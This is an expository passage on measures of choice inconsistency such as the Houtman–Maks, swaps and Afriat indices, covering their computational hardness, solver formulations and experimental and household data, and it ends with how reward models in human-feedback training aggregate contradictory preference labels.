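When the rows and columns follow a ranking from best to worst, the entries below the diagonal are its swaps. For the ranking x, y, z, they add up to 21. Finding the order that minimizes this sum is called the linear ordering problem. In its graph version, the nodes are options and the arrows are weighted by the numbers in the table. The analyst breaks every cycle by removing arrows with the smallest possible total weight, whereas for Houtman–Maks the analyst removes nodes.

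For each pair, any ranking needs at least as many swaps as the smaller of the pair's two numbers. In the example these minimums add up to 21, so no ranking can need fewer than 21 swaps. Subtracting each pair's smaller number from its larger one leaves x→y with 40, x→z with 50 and y→z with 8. These arrows form no cycle, so the ranking x, y, z agrees with all of them and needs exactly 21 swaps.

The same shortcut works for all P-monotone data, because the true ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. The swaps ranking is therefore easy to compute whenever the recovery theorem applies. A search is needed only when the majorities form a cycle. In the earlier example with two large groups of choices, the remaining arrows are x→y with 30 percent, y→z with 50 percent and z→x with 10 percent. Removing z→x, the arrow with the smallest percentage, breaks the cycle and brings the total to 20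 percent.

When the list of options is short, a program can find the best ranking under either index without checking every ranking. It builds the ranking from the top down. The amount that the next option adds to the index depends on which options are already above it but not on their order, so the program needs to keep only the best order for each set of options. Twenty options have 1,048,576 such sets. Each additional option doubles the number of sets, but additional observations add little to the program's work.

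There is no such table for the version of the swaps index that Lu and Netzer use for shoppers, because a budget contains infinitely many bundles.

### How hard the two problems are

Computer scientists call a method fast, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP, a large class that includes many scheduling and routing problems. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

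Cherchye and colleagues proved that the Houtman–Maks index is NP-hard to compute by translating another hard problem, the independent set problem, into purchases. That problem is to find the largest group of nodes in a network with no two linked. They assign each node one good and one purchase. In each purchase, the shopper buys one unit of that node's good at a price of 1, while the goods of linked nodes cost a small fraction of 1 and all other goods cost 2. Two purchases then contradict each other exactly when their nodes are linked. The largest consistent set of purchases therefore corresponds to the largest unlinked group, so a fast method for computing the index would also solve the independent set problem quickly.

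The same translation shows that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always find a consistent set that is at least a fixed fraction of the size of the largest one, whether that fraction is a half or one percent.

This result concerns the number of purchases kept, but the number deleted can be easier to approximate. In the translated records, every contradiction involves a pair of purchases. A program could repeatedly find a contradictory pair and delete both purchases. Any repair must delete at least one purchase from each of these pairs, so the program deletes at most twice as many as necessary. If the smallest repair of a 50-purchase record deletes 5, the program deletes at most 10. If the smallest repair deletes 30, the guarantee doesn't help, because the program could delete all 50.

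Computing the swaps index is NP-hard too. Choices from two-option menus can produce any pattern of arrows between options, with one choice for each arrow. Computing the index is therefore at least as hard as feedback arc set, the standard NP-hard problem of finding the fewest arrows to remove so that no cycle remains. The two indices are equal on two-option menus, so the argument also covers Houtman–Maks.

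A crude approximation for the swaps index is to take any ranking and its reverse, and keep whichever has fewer disagreements with the data. Each pairwise comparison agrees with one of the two, so the ranking kept agrees with at least half of the comparisons. This guarantee is weak when the data are nearly consistent. In the example, it allows up to 70 disagreements in 140 comparisons, but the best ranking has only 21.

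Afriat's index does have a fast exact method, also due to Cherchye and colleagues. The index applies the same income cut to every purchase, and a revealed preference can disappear only at a limited number of values of the cut. The program sorts these values and repeatedly halves the list, testing the axiom each time. The Houtman–Maks index is harder to compute because each purchase can be kept or dropped separately. Varian's index allows a different income cut for each purchase and is also NP-hard to compute.

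### From set covering to integer programming

Hardness results describe the worst case, and many actual records are much easier to solve. Dean and Martin compute the Houtman–Maks index by listing the cycles in the graph and then finding the smallest set of purchases that includes at least one from every cycle. This is a minimum set covering problem, and engineers had already developed good software for it because it arises in tasks such as train scheduling.

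For the five purchases, let d1 to d5 equal 1 for a deleted purchase and 0 for one that stays. The program minimizes their sum subject to three conditions, one for each cycle:

- d1 + d5 ≥ 1
- d2 + d3 ≥ 1
- d1 + d3 + d4 ≥ 1

The first two conditions have no purchase in common, so meeting both requires at least two deletions. Deleting purchases 1 and 3 meets all three conditions, so two deletions are enough. On larger problems, solvers similarly find a lower bound by temporarily allowing fractions such as half a deletion, then search for a whole-number solution that matches it.

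Dean and Martin tested the method on an experiment in which 93 people each divided tokens between two accounts 50 times. An earlier program had failed to find the exact index for six of them, and the new method took less than an eighth of a second for each. For one of these people, the earlier program had shown only that deleting 17 choices would be enough to make the rest consistent, while the true minimum was 5. This person was fairly consistent, with an index of 0.10, but the earlier bound allowed an index of up to 0.34.

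The graphs for some records have too many cycles to list in practice. *Consistent Subsets* (Heufer and Hjertstrand, 2014) avoids listing them by using a mixed-integer program, a problem with linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program gives each purchase a utility number. If it keeps a purchase, that purchase's number must be at least as high as that of any bundle the shopper could have afforded, and strictly higher if that bundle was cheaper. No set of numbers can meet these conditions if the kept purchases contain a forbidden cycle. The program took at most 3.3 seconds per person on the same experiment.

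Heufer and Hjertstrand also describe a faster method for records with two goods. Any such record that violates GARP contains a pair of purchases that contradict each other directly, so the program can ignore longer cycles. It repeatedly deletes the purchase involved in the most contradictions. The method took at most 0.4 seconds per person and needs no optimization software. A later section describes a similar greedy method for AI judges.

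Greedy deletion can remove too many observations. Suppose one purchase contradicts three others, and each of those three also contradicts one further purchase of its own. Greedy deletion first removes the purchase with three contradictions. This leaves three separate contradictory pairs, and it must remove one purchase from each, for a total of four. Removing only the three purchases with two contradictions each would have eliminated every contradiction. Such cases appear to be rare in experimental data.

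*Consistent subsets* (Demetry and Hjertstrand, 2023) provides this method as a Stata command. The command also accepts records with more than two goods, but it still checks only pairs of purchases. In the record of five purchases, it could delete 2 and 5 and leave the cycle 1→3→4→1. Ignoring longer cycles can make the reported index too low, and greedy deletion can make it too high, so with more than two goods the index is not a reliable upper or lower bound.

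### A smaller integer program

Demuynck and Rehbeck's 2023 formulation solved several classic experimental data sets within seconds, but it becomes slow for long records. It has a yes-or-no variable for every ordered pair of purchases, or about a million variables for 1,000 purchases. It also uses large constants to switch off the conditions on deleted purchases. To find a bound, the solver allows fractional deletions, and deleting a small fraction of a purchase is enough to satisfy many of these conditions, so the bound is weak.

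He and Hu replaced this with a formulation that has only one yes-or-no variable and one number for each purchase. They proved that a test of GARP needs to know only whether each alternative bundle was cheaper than the one bought, equally expensive or more expensive, and not by how much. For n purchases, the method sets a step a(i,j) to −1/(n+1) if bundle j was cheaper than bundle i at the prices of purchase i, to 0 if it cost the same, and to n/(n+1) if it cost more. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when there are numbers φ, one for each purchase, such that

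φ(j) − φ(i) ≤ a(i,j) for every i and j

Around any cycle, the differences on the left add up to zero, so the steps on the right must add up to at least zero. A cycle that violates GARP has only zero and negative steps, with at least one negative, so its sum is below zero and no suitable numbers exist. Any cycle with a positive step has at most n − 1 negative ones, so its sum is at least 1/(n+1). With five purchases, the steps are −1/6 for a cheaper bundle and 5/6 for a more expensive one. The cycle 1→3→4→1 adds up to −1/2, so at least one of its purchases must be removed.

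To compute the index, the solver imposes these conditions only for the purchases it keeps. He and Hu also worked out the tightest possible linear conditions for each pair of purchases, so large constants aren't needed. For example, if two purchases contradict each other directly, the solver can keep at most one of them, and if it keeps a fraction of each, the fractions must add up to at most one.

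He and Hu compared the two formulations on 179 simulated records, with a limit of one hour each. The new formulation solved 159 and the older one solved 101.

| Simulated shoppers | Records | Solved by new formulation | Solved by older formulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady spending habits with some noise | 119 | 119 | 79 |
| Random choices, two goods | 30 | 30 | 14 |
| Random choices, five goods, 200 purchases | 10 | 10 | 8 |
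| Random choices, five goods, 500 or 1,000 purchases | 20 | 0 | 0 |

On the noisy records, the new formulation took 33.04 seconds on average, while the older one took 1,404.98 seconds. The true difference is larger because He and Hu counted each unfinished run as one hour. The older formulation did not finish on any of the noisy records with 1,000 purchases.

The noisy records are closer to human data, since their average index is only about 0.06. The 20 unsolved records come from shoppers who choose completely at random among five goods, and the solver found no consistent subsets containing more than about a third of their purchases. A best-fitting ranking would also be least meaningful for these records.

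The older formulation also gave a wrong answer for one record of 500 purchases. It returned 487 as the largest number of consistent purchases, but the 487 it selected violated GARP, and the true maximum was 486. The formulation needs a constant smaller than the smallest relevant price difference, which here was about 0.0000006, but the solver treats anything below 0.000001 as rounding error. The mistake lowers the index only from 0.028 to 0.026, but no utility function explains the supposedly consistent subset.

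### When testing is easy but repair is hard

Testing whether a whole record satisfies GARP is fast, but finding its largest consistent part is not. He and Hu (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability*, found the same contrast in survey data. They study a test that Seror introduced in 2026 for people who have an ideal set of answers, or peak. Respondents answer the same questions over several rounds, with a different constraint on their answers each time.

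A shopper always prefers more of a good, but a survey respondent may prefer a higher or lower answer depending on where the peak lies. A candidate peak determines the direction of improvement in each round, and the analyst can then run an ordinary GARP test. With n rounds, there could be 2^n patterns of directions to try. He and Hu proved that, for peaks that differ from all the recorded answers, at most 2(m + 1)n patterns need testing, where m is the number of questions. For 10 questions and 20 rounds, this reduces 1,048,576 patterns to at most 440. Testing each recorded answer as a possible peak adds at most 20 cases.

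Finding the largest share of rounds that fit a common peak is still NP-hard. He and Hu show how to turn any record of T purchases into a survey with 2T + 1 rounds. The largest consistent set of rounds has exactly T + 1 more observations than the largest consistent set of purchases, so a fast method for the survey index would also give a fast method for the ordinary one.

### What an unfinished search can establish

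A solver that runs out of time usually reports the best repair it has found and a bound on how good any repair could be, and the true index lies between the two. In He and Hu's results for the random records with five goods and 500 purchases, the average index is between roughly 0.66 and 0.68, which is precise enough for most purposes. For 1,000 purchases, the range widens to roughly 0.70 to 0.86.

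The best repair a solver finds can be far from the true minimum. In the records of 1,000 random purchases, the largest consistent subsets the solver found averaged 143 purchases. In the records of 500, simulated in the same way, they averaged about 160. The solver would therefore probably have found a larger consistent subset in a random half of each longer record than it found in the whole record.

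The analyst should also run a GARP test on the purchases the solver keeps. The test is fast and would have exposed the error in the subset of 487. It can confirm that the remaining purchases are consistent, but not that the solver removed as few as possible.

Leaving out people whose records the solver could not finish would bias a comparison between groups, since they tend to be the least consistent. Treating the best repair found as the true index would bias it the other way, by overstating inconsistency. For one person, the best repair found used 17 deletions when only 5 were necessary. Reporting the lower and upper bounds on the index for each unfinished record avoids both problems.

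An unfinished search may still determine the order of some pairs. To check whether x belongs above y, the analyst can compute a lower bound on the number of swaps for any ranking that puts y above x. If this bound is higher than the total for a ranking already found, every swaps ranking puts x above y. In the example of one hundred choices, any ranking with y above x needs at least 50 + 0 + 11 = 61 swaps, but the minimum is 21, so x must rank above y.

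The same approach works for individual purchases under Houtman–Maks. Suppose the analyst must delete purchase 4 from the record of five purchases. The cycles 1→5→1 and 2→3→2 remain and share no purchase, so each requires another deletion, for a total of at least three. Two deletions are already known to be enough to make the record consistent, so every largest consistent subset includes purchase 4.

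## What experiments and household purchases show

Solvers can compute both indices exactly for most records, so researchers can check how inconsistent people are and how much the choice of index matters. In one of the most widely reused experiments, reported in *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry offered bundles of potato chips and fruit juice to 31 children aged about 7, 42 aged about 11, and 55 undergraduates aged about 21. In the youngest group, 74 percent violated GARP at least once, compared with 38 percent of the 11-year-olds and 35 percent of the undergraduates.

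### Eleven menus of chips and juice

Each participant chose from eleven menus of three to seven bundles. One menu offered six units of one good, three units of that good plus one of the other, or two units of the other. Participants circled the bundle they liked best on each page and could revise their answers. The experimenters then picked one page and gave the participant the bundle circled there, so participants had a reason to take every page seriously. Listing the bundles also meant that the children didn't have to calculate which ones fit a budget.

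On average, 4.3 of a 7-year-old's eleven choices conflicted with at least one other choice, compared with 2.1 for the 11-year-olds and 2.0 for the undergraduates. For comparison, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry simulated people who chose at random, picking each bundle as often as the real participants had. The simulated people averaged 8.3 conflicting choices, and only 2 percent of them had none. Among the 7-year-olds, 26 percent had none, so even the youngest group was clearly not choosing at random.

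The percentages depend on the menus, though. More people would probably choose inconsistently on a longer or harder test, so the results do not show that 65 percent of undergraduates are consistent in general, or that consistency stops improving at age 11.

### Comparing the indices person by person

Apesteguia and Ballester reanalyzed these choices, considering only rankings that place a bundle above any other with less of one good and no more of the other. They found 70 of the 128 participants fully consistent, and ordered the other 58 from most to least consistent by each index. The rank correlation with the swaps index was .97 for Houtman–Maks, .83 for a count of conflicting pairs of choices, and .51 for Afriat's index.

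The correlation of .97 is high partly because most of the 58 made only one small mistake. Apesteguia and Ballester's figures for individuals show that 34 of them needed one removal and one swap, the lowest possible score for an inconsistent person under either index. Another 11 needed equal numbers of removals and swaps, so the two indices gave different values for only 13 people. The table shows four participants for whom the choice of measure matters.

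| Participant | Age group | Removals | Swaps | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | 21 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 60 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 28 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Participant 119, an undergraduate, is more consistent than participant 60, a sixth grader, by the Houtman–Maks index but less consistent by the swaps index. Participant 119 made two mistakes and passed over several better bundles in making them, while participant 60 made three mistakes but passed over only one better bundle each time.

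Participant 119's choices are worth following in detail, because the two indices also disagree about what this person likes. Write (4,1) for four units of the first good and one of the second. Three of the eleven choices matter most:

- (4,1) from {(5,0), (4,1), (3,2), (2,3), (1,4), (0,5)}
- (2,0) from {(2,0), (1,3), (0,6)}
- (0,3) from {(6,0), (4,1), (2,2), (0,3)}

Removing the first two choices makes the rest consistent. The third choice then places (0,3) above (4,1). The bundles (2,3), (1,4) and (0,5) all contain at least as much of both goods as (0,3), so they also rank above (4,1). So does (3,2), which the participant chose over (0,3) from another menu. The participant therefore passed over four higher-ranked bundles in choosing (4,1) and two in choosing (2,0), for a total of six swaps.

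A ranking with (4,1) above (0,3) needs only five swaps. It contradicts the third choice, which adds one swap, but (1,4) and (0,5) can now rank below (4,1), which saves two. The swaps ranking thus contradicts three choices but avoids one large error, while the Houtman–Maks ranking contradicts only two choices but includes that error. A correlation between index values cannot show this disagreement because it compares how people are ordered by consistency, not how each person's bundles are ordered.

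The other two participants help explain the lower correlations. Participant 28 has more conflicting pairs than participant 119, but two small mistakes account for all of them. Participant 12 needs six swaps, among the highest totals in the experiment, yet has an Afriat index of only 0.125. By that index, the participant's worst contradiction is between (2,3) and (3,2). When the participant chose either one, the other would have cost 12.5 percent less, so a small cut in income removes the contradiction no matter how many better bundles the participant passed over.

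### The same people in an experiment and a supermarket

Researchers have used consistency scores to measure how well people make decisions, and have linked the scores to wealth and education. Using the scores this way makes sense only if people who are consistent in one setting tend to be consistent in others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency*, tested whether they are, with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China.

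The data cover 24 months of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases. The same customers took part in an experiment with 22 rounds. In each round they divided 100 tokens between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each had a 50 percent chance. The tokens' cash value differed between accounts and changed from round to round, so each round had its own budget.

In a second experiment, 302 other customers completed the same risk task and two more. In one they shared money with another participant, and in the other they split a fixed budget between ham and tomatoes. The table gives the rank correlations between people's scores in different settings.

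| Settings compared | Afriat index | Houtman–Maks index |
|---|---|---|
| Risk task and supermarket | −0.011 | 0.050 |
| Risk task and sharing task | 0.412 | 0.449 |
| Risk task and food task | 0.305 | 0.325 |
| Sharing task and food task | 0.254 | 0.306 |

Neither correlation in the first row differs significantly from zero, so people's consistency in the experiment did not help predict their consistency as shoppers. Scores were also only weakly related within the supermarket data. Chen, Liu and colleagues found correlations of the Afriat index between −0.046 and 0.173 when they compared different pairs of food categories, such as snacks and meat against vegetables and fruit, and between 0.112 and 0.186 when they compared different two-year periods.

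The correlation between the Afriat and Houtman–Maks indices was much higher, at 0.756 in the risk task and 0.698 in the supermarket. Two indices can therefore largely identify the same people as consistent in one set of choices, although neither predicts who will be consistent in another.

Index values from different settings are also hard to compare directly, because some budgets give people fewer chances to contradict themselves. This was true of the supermarket budgets, where simulated random choices had a Houtman–Maks index of 0.140, compared with 0.303 in the risk task. The customers averaged 0.075 in the supermarket and 0.117 in the risk task. A lower index means fewer inconsistencies, but compared with random choice, the customers did better in the risk task.

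A different test supports this. Chen, Liu and colleagues kept each person's budgets fixed but shuffled the shares of spending among them, then checked whether the real choices were more consistent than nearly all the shuffled ones. In the risk task, 77 percent of people passed, and in the supermarket, 23 percent did. Those who passed in the risk task were no more likely than the others to pass in the supermarket.

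Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills instead of one, because the experiment posed an unfamiliar, abstract problem, whereas shopping is routine. The moderate correlations between the experimental tasks may partly come from habits in using the same kind of screen. When the prices were similar, some participants kept choosing options near the middle of the list. Of those who did this in the risk task, 45 percent also did it in the sharing task, compared with 20 percent of the others.

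### Measuring the same person twice

Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, examined whether a person's Afriat and Houtman–Maks scores stay the same when the person repeats the same task. They used eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total.

They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than measurement error. By the standard they adopted, reliability is poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, and good above 0.75.

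In the main experiment, 148 people made 40 choices about sharing money with their best friend, then did the task again. Each person used three versions of the task, which showed the options as a diagram, a slider or a list of bundles.

| Comparison | Afriat index | Houtman–Maks index |
|---|---|---|
| Same task repeated, diagram | 0.515 | 0.505 |
| Same task repeated, bundles | 0.497 | 0.640 |
| Same task repeated, slider | 0.434 | 0.343 |
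| Different versions, first round | 0.408 | 0.321 |
| Different versions, second round | 0.372 | 0.275 |

None of these figures is good, and changing only how the screen presented the options lowered most of them. Nitsch and colleagues got similar results when they reanalyzed five published datasets. The reliability of the Houtman–Maks index ranged from 0.158 to 0.685 in those datasets, and that of the Afriat index from 0.183 to 0.503. Neither index was consistently more reliable than the other.

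Time made little difference to reliability, which was 0.511 for Afriat and 0.526 for Houtman–Maks across the two occasions when 97 of the 148 people returned about five months later. Letting the returning participants revise some of their earlier choices did not make them more consistent or their scores more reliable. Revision should have helped if slips were the problem.

Nitsch and colleagues think the main cause of the low reliability is that people differ too little. Reliability depends on the spread of true scores as well as on error. It is 0.5 when true scores and errors vary equally, but falls to 0.2 if the standard deviation of true scores is halved and the error stays the same. Most participants were highly consistent, and repeated scores for the same person were fairly close. But the group's average score predicted a person's next score about twice as accurately as their own previous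 score did.

In an earlier memory experiment, Nitsch and Kalenscher (2021) found essentially no reliability between two measurements of consistency. However, the participants' choices were indistinguishable from random ones, so there may have been no stable differences to measure.

Low reliability also limits how strongly scores from two settings can correlate. By a standard formula, the observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.5 in the experiment and 0.15 in the supermarket, in line with the figures above, Afriat index scores from the two settings would correlate at only about 0.27 even if they measured exactly the same trait.

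Chen, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.011, which is well below that, and with 1,055 people the standard error is only about 0.03. Unreliable scores alone therefore do not explain the result, which is strong evidence against a single general trait. A weak link remains possible, because unreliable scores would reduce a true correlation of 0.1 to about 0.03.

A low index in one experiment describes those choices reasonably well but is a poor basis for labeling the person. Group averages are more reliable because individual measurement errors tend to cancel out. The difference between 7- and 11-year-olds could therefore be real even if the test cannot reliably distinguish one 7-year-old from another.

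### What purchase records mix together

An experimenter sets the menus and collects all the choices in one sitting, so tastes have little time to change. Purchase records cover what people buy with their own money, often over years, but the analyst has to reconstruct the menus and assume that tastes stayed the same.

Stockpiling can produce a contradiction even if tastes never change. Suppose soda and juice both cost $2 a bottle one fortnight, and a household buys five bottles of soda and two of juice for $14. It could have bought two of soda and five of juice for the same price. The next fortnight soda falls to $1, but the household still has some left, so it buys two bottles of soda and five of juice for $12. Its earlier purchase would now have cost only $9. Because the analyst sees only purchases, the household's choices violate GARP even though it may have drunk the same amount of soda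 in both fortnights.

Tastes also change. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that customers' preferences in spring differed from those in fall and winter, with a shift from meat toward vegetables. They tested whether purchases from two seasons were less consistent together than apart. Combining spring and fall raised the Afriat index by an average of 0.012 above the higher of the two seasons' scores. Some increase is inevitable because a longer record has more chances for contradiction. When the same purchases were split at random instead of by season, the increase was 0.009. The difference is statistically significant but small, so changes between seasons seem to explain only a little of the inconsistency.

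Reconstructed prices are another source of error. Chen, Liu and colleagues calculated each customer's meat price by dividing monthly spending on meat, at shelf prices, by the kilograms bought. A customer who switches from beef at 60 yuan a kilogram to pork at 30 appears to face a halved price, though shelf prices haven't changed. They therefore repeated the analysis with only pork and leafy vegetables, and again with the same monthly prices for everyone, and the correlations barely changed.

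Harbaugh, Krause and Berry point out that studies of household purchases often have little power to detect violations of GARP, because prices move only slightly and researchers combine many goods into broad categories. If budgets rarely cross, almost any purchases will satisfy GARP.

### Compensation for a quarter less soda

Purchase records can still help answer practical questions, such as how much a household would need in return for giving up some soda. Chen, Lanier and Quah studied this question using two years of records from 267 American households. They grouped non-alcoholic drinks into soda and everything else, and treated each two-week period as one observation, which gave a median of 44 observations per household. Only 16 households, or 6 percent, satisfied GARP.

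For each household, they took the purchase with the median amount of soda, reduced the soda by 25 percent, and asked how much the other drinks would have to increase for the household to be no worse off. They answered this with the robust preference relation, which keeps only the comparisons shared by all utility functions that fit well enough.

Because that relation is incomplete, it gives a range instead of a single amount. The household robustly prefers its original drinks below the lower bound and the new combination above the upper bound. Between the bounds, the data do not determine which it prefers. The table shows how the bounds vary across households when the Varian index measures fit.

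| Increase in other drinks | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| Upper bound | 29% | 63% | 144% |

The ranges are wide. Suppose a household usually buys 4 liters of soda and 8 liters of other drinks, and its bounds equal the two medians. To make up for losing 1 liter of soda, it would need at least 0.8 liters more of the other drinks, and 5 liters more would be enough. If every household received 40 percent more of the other drinks, about 40 percent would robustly prefer the new combination and 10 percent the original. The preferences of the remaining half could not be determined from the records.

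The Afriat and Houtman–Maks indices gave broadly similar results. The correlation between the Houtman–Maks and Varian upper bounds was 0.908, and the correlation between their lower bounds was 0.776. The correlations between Afriat and Varian were 0.975 and 0.996. To compare the widths of the ranges, Chen, Lanier and Quah counted how often one index's range lay strictly inside another's.

| Indices compared | First gives the narrower range | Second gives the narrower range |
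|---|---|---|
| Varian and Afriat | 91.76% of households | – |
| Houtman–Maks and Afriat | 74.16% | – |
| Varian and Houtman–Maks | 19.85% | 1.87% |

The Varian and Houtman–Maks indices gave the same range for 76.78 percent of households, even though they often ranked households differently by inconsistency, with a rank correlation of only 0.640.

Chen, Lanier and Quah consider the Varian index the best performer because its ranges are usually the narrowest. But a narrow range is an advantage only if it contains the compensation these households would really have accepted, which no one knows. Chen, Lanier and Quah also dropped households that bought little soda and a few that scored very poorly on the Varian index, so the results may not extend to the least consistent shoppers.

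Soda is also easy to store, so households can stock up during sales. Their purchases then vary more than their consumption, which makes them seem more willing to replace soda with other drinks than they are. All three indices use the same purchase data, so this error would affect all of them, and their agreement does not rule it out.

### Consistent choices that are not preferences

Experimenters avoid the problem of stockpiling, but they do not observe true preferences either. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry first tried to use economics faculty and graduate students as the adult comparison group. In interviews afterwards, these participants said they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they liked. Most chose bundles containing only one of the two goods, knowing this would satisfy GARP. The researchers then switched to undergraduates who had not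 yet studied revealed preference.

Every page of the experiment also listed the bundles in the same order, from the most juice to the least. A child who circled the first bundle on every page would have taken only juice and made perfectly consistent choices. The swaps and Houtman–Maks indices would both be zero, and the best-fitting ranking under each would place bundles with more juice higher, even if the child preferred chips.

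## What theory shows is lost when a reward model minimizes label disagreements

Developers also use recorded choices to train AI chatbots. They show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Each answer is a preference label. The developers use the labels to fit a reward model, a function that gives every response a numerical score, and then adjust the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, some choices contradict others because labelers make mistakes and disagree with one another.

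### Labels are choices from two options

A label records a choice from a menu of two responses. A reward model ranks the responses to each prompt by score, assuming no ties. The ranking contradicts a label when the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one. The disagreement count is the number of contradicted labels.

As the first section explained, the swaps and Houtman–Maks indices coincide when every menu has two options. With pairwise labels, both equal the smallest share of labels that any ranking contradicts. A reward model that minimizes disagreements and can assign any score to any response therefore puts the responses in a swaps ranking, which is one that contradicts the fewest labels. If the labels are treated as votes, this is the method voting theorists call Kemeny's rule.

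The recovery theorem for the swaps index also applies here. If the better response in every pair gets at least half of the labels, no ranking disagrees with fewer labels than the true one.

The disagreement count depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged. The size of the scores matters later, though, when developers train the chatbot. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of that training:

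new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β sets how strongly training favors high scores. Two reward models with the same disagreement count can therefore lead to very different chatbots.

### What standard training minimizes

Developers rarely minimize the number of disagreements directly. It is hard to minimize, as the section on computation explained, and it changes only when two scores cross. A small adjustment to the scores usually leaves it the same, so it gives no direction for the gradual methods used to train neural networks.

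Standard training instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeler chooses one response over another depends on the gap between their scores:

probability of choosing y over y′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Developers choose the scores that make the labels most probable, which means minimizing the logistic loss:

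L(r) = Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))), summed over all labels

A label adds 0.69 to the loss if the two responses have equal scores, 0.05 if the chosen response leads by 3, and 3.05 if it trails by 3. A contradicted label adds 1 to the disagreement count, regardless of the gap between the scores.

The two methods can rank the same responses differently. Suppose labelers compare three responses, with ten labels for each pair.

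| Pair | Labels | Share choosing the first | Share implied by the logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 6–4 | 60% | 46% |
| a and c | 6–4 | 60% | 74% |
| b and c | 9–1 | 90% | 76% |

The ranking a, b, c contradicts 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 of the 30 labels. The ranking b, a, c contradicts 6 + 4 + 1 = 11, and every other ranking contradicts at least 13. Minimizing disagreements therefore gives a, b, c. The logistic fit gives scores of about 1.03 for a, 1.17 for b and 0 for c, so its order is b, a, c.

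The logistic fit orders the responses by total wins. Response a won 12 comparisons, b won 13 and c won 5. The loss is at its minimum only when the scores predict as many wins for each response as it actually had, because otherwise a small change to some score would lower the loss. For a, the scores predict 4.6 wins against b and 7.4 against c, for a total of 12. When labelers compare every pair equally often, a response with more wins needs a higher score to meet this condition.

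Ranking options by their average success against the others is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed as a voting rule in the 18th century. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that standard reward learning ranks responses by Borda count when the model can give each response any score and labelers compare random pairs. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Zermelo. The resulting ranking can go against a majority, as the example shows. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge and colleagues found that this can happen even when every pair has the same number of labels.

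The labels here do not give strong evidence about the order of a and b under either method. The ranking with the fewest disagreements has two fewer than the next best, and forcing a and b to have equal scores would raise the logistic loss only from 18.14 to 18.18. But more labels in the same proportions would not make the methods agree. With ten thousand labels per pair, each method would give the same order as before, with far more apparent support.

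### Should a or b come first?

One argument for a is that most labelers choose it over either alternative. If the true order is a, b, c, these labels meet the condition of the recovery theorem, so minimizing disagreements finds that order, but the logistic fit does not. The ranking a, b, c is also the most likely one if every label is equally likely to be wrong.

The order of a and b under the logistic fit also depends on c. Without c, both methods would put a first, by 6 to 4. Minimizing disagreements avoids this dependence as long as the majorities form a ranking, because removing a response doesn't change the majorities among the rest.

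People can exploit this dependence. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero et al., 2025) describes five people ranking colors. Two report red, green, blue and three report blue, red, green. Red wins 7 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the logistic fit puts red first, although three of the five people rank blue first. Suppose the first two actually like green least. Their honest ranking would be red, blue, green, which would give blue 8 wins and red 7. By pretending to prefer green to blue, they put their favorite first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labelers have this incentive. Minimizing disagreements puts blue first either way, although Kemeny's rule can be manipulated in other cases.

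The case for b depends on the margins. If labelers find close comparisons harder, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, then b's 9–1 win over c is evidence that b is far above c, while a's 6–4 win over c suggests that a is only slightly above c. The disagreement count treats both results as evidence of which response is higher, but not of how much higher it is.

However, these labels fit the Bradley–Terry model poorly. Odds of 3 to 2 for a over b and 9 to 1 for b over c imply odds of 27 to 2 for a over c, or 93 percent, but only 60 percent of the labels for that pair favor a. With ten labels per pair, a misfit this large would arise by chance roughly 9 percent of the time. With a hundred per pair, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the argument from margins would be much weaker.

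Another argument for b does not depend on the model. The labels could come from a population in which 50 percent rank the responses a, b, c, 40 percent rank them b, c, a, and 10 percent rank them a, c, b. Then a is the favorite of 60 percent but the last choice of 40 percent, while b is the last choice of only 10 percent. Someone looking for a compromise would reasonably pick b. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that seeking broad acceptability can favor bland responses over distinctive ones.

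Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the logistic fit orders responses by their average utility if the unrecorded influences on labels act as random errors with the same distribution for every response, and if a mild further condition holds. Minimizing disagreements gives the same order in that case, because most labels for each pair favor the response with the higher average utility. The choice between the methods matters when the errors or disagreements concern some responses more than others, as with a and c.

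Halpern and colleagues report that many developers keep only the majority label for each pair before fitting the reward model. The loss stays the same, but the model now ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. Response a wins two contests, b wins one and c none, so the order becomes a, b, c. Whenever the majorities form a ranking, this method finds it, and that ranking has the fewest disagreements with the original labels. But the method treats the 9–1 and 6–4 results the same. The majority labels are also perfectly consistent, so widening the gaps between scores always lowers the loss, and developers have to add a penalty on large scores to keep them finite.

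### Reweighting the comparisons

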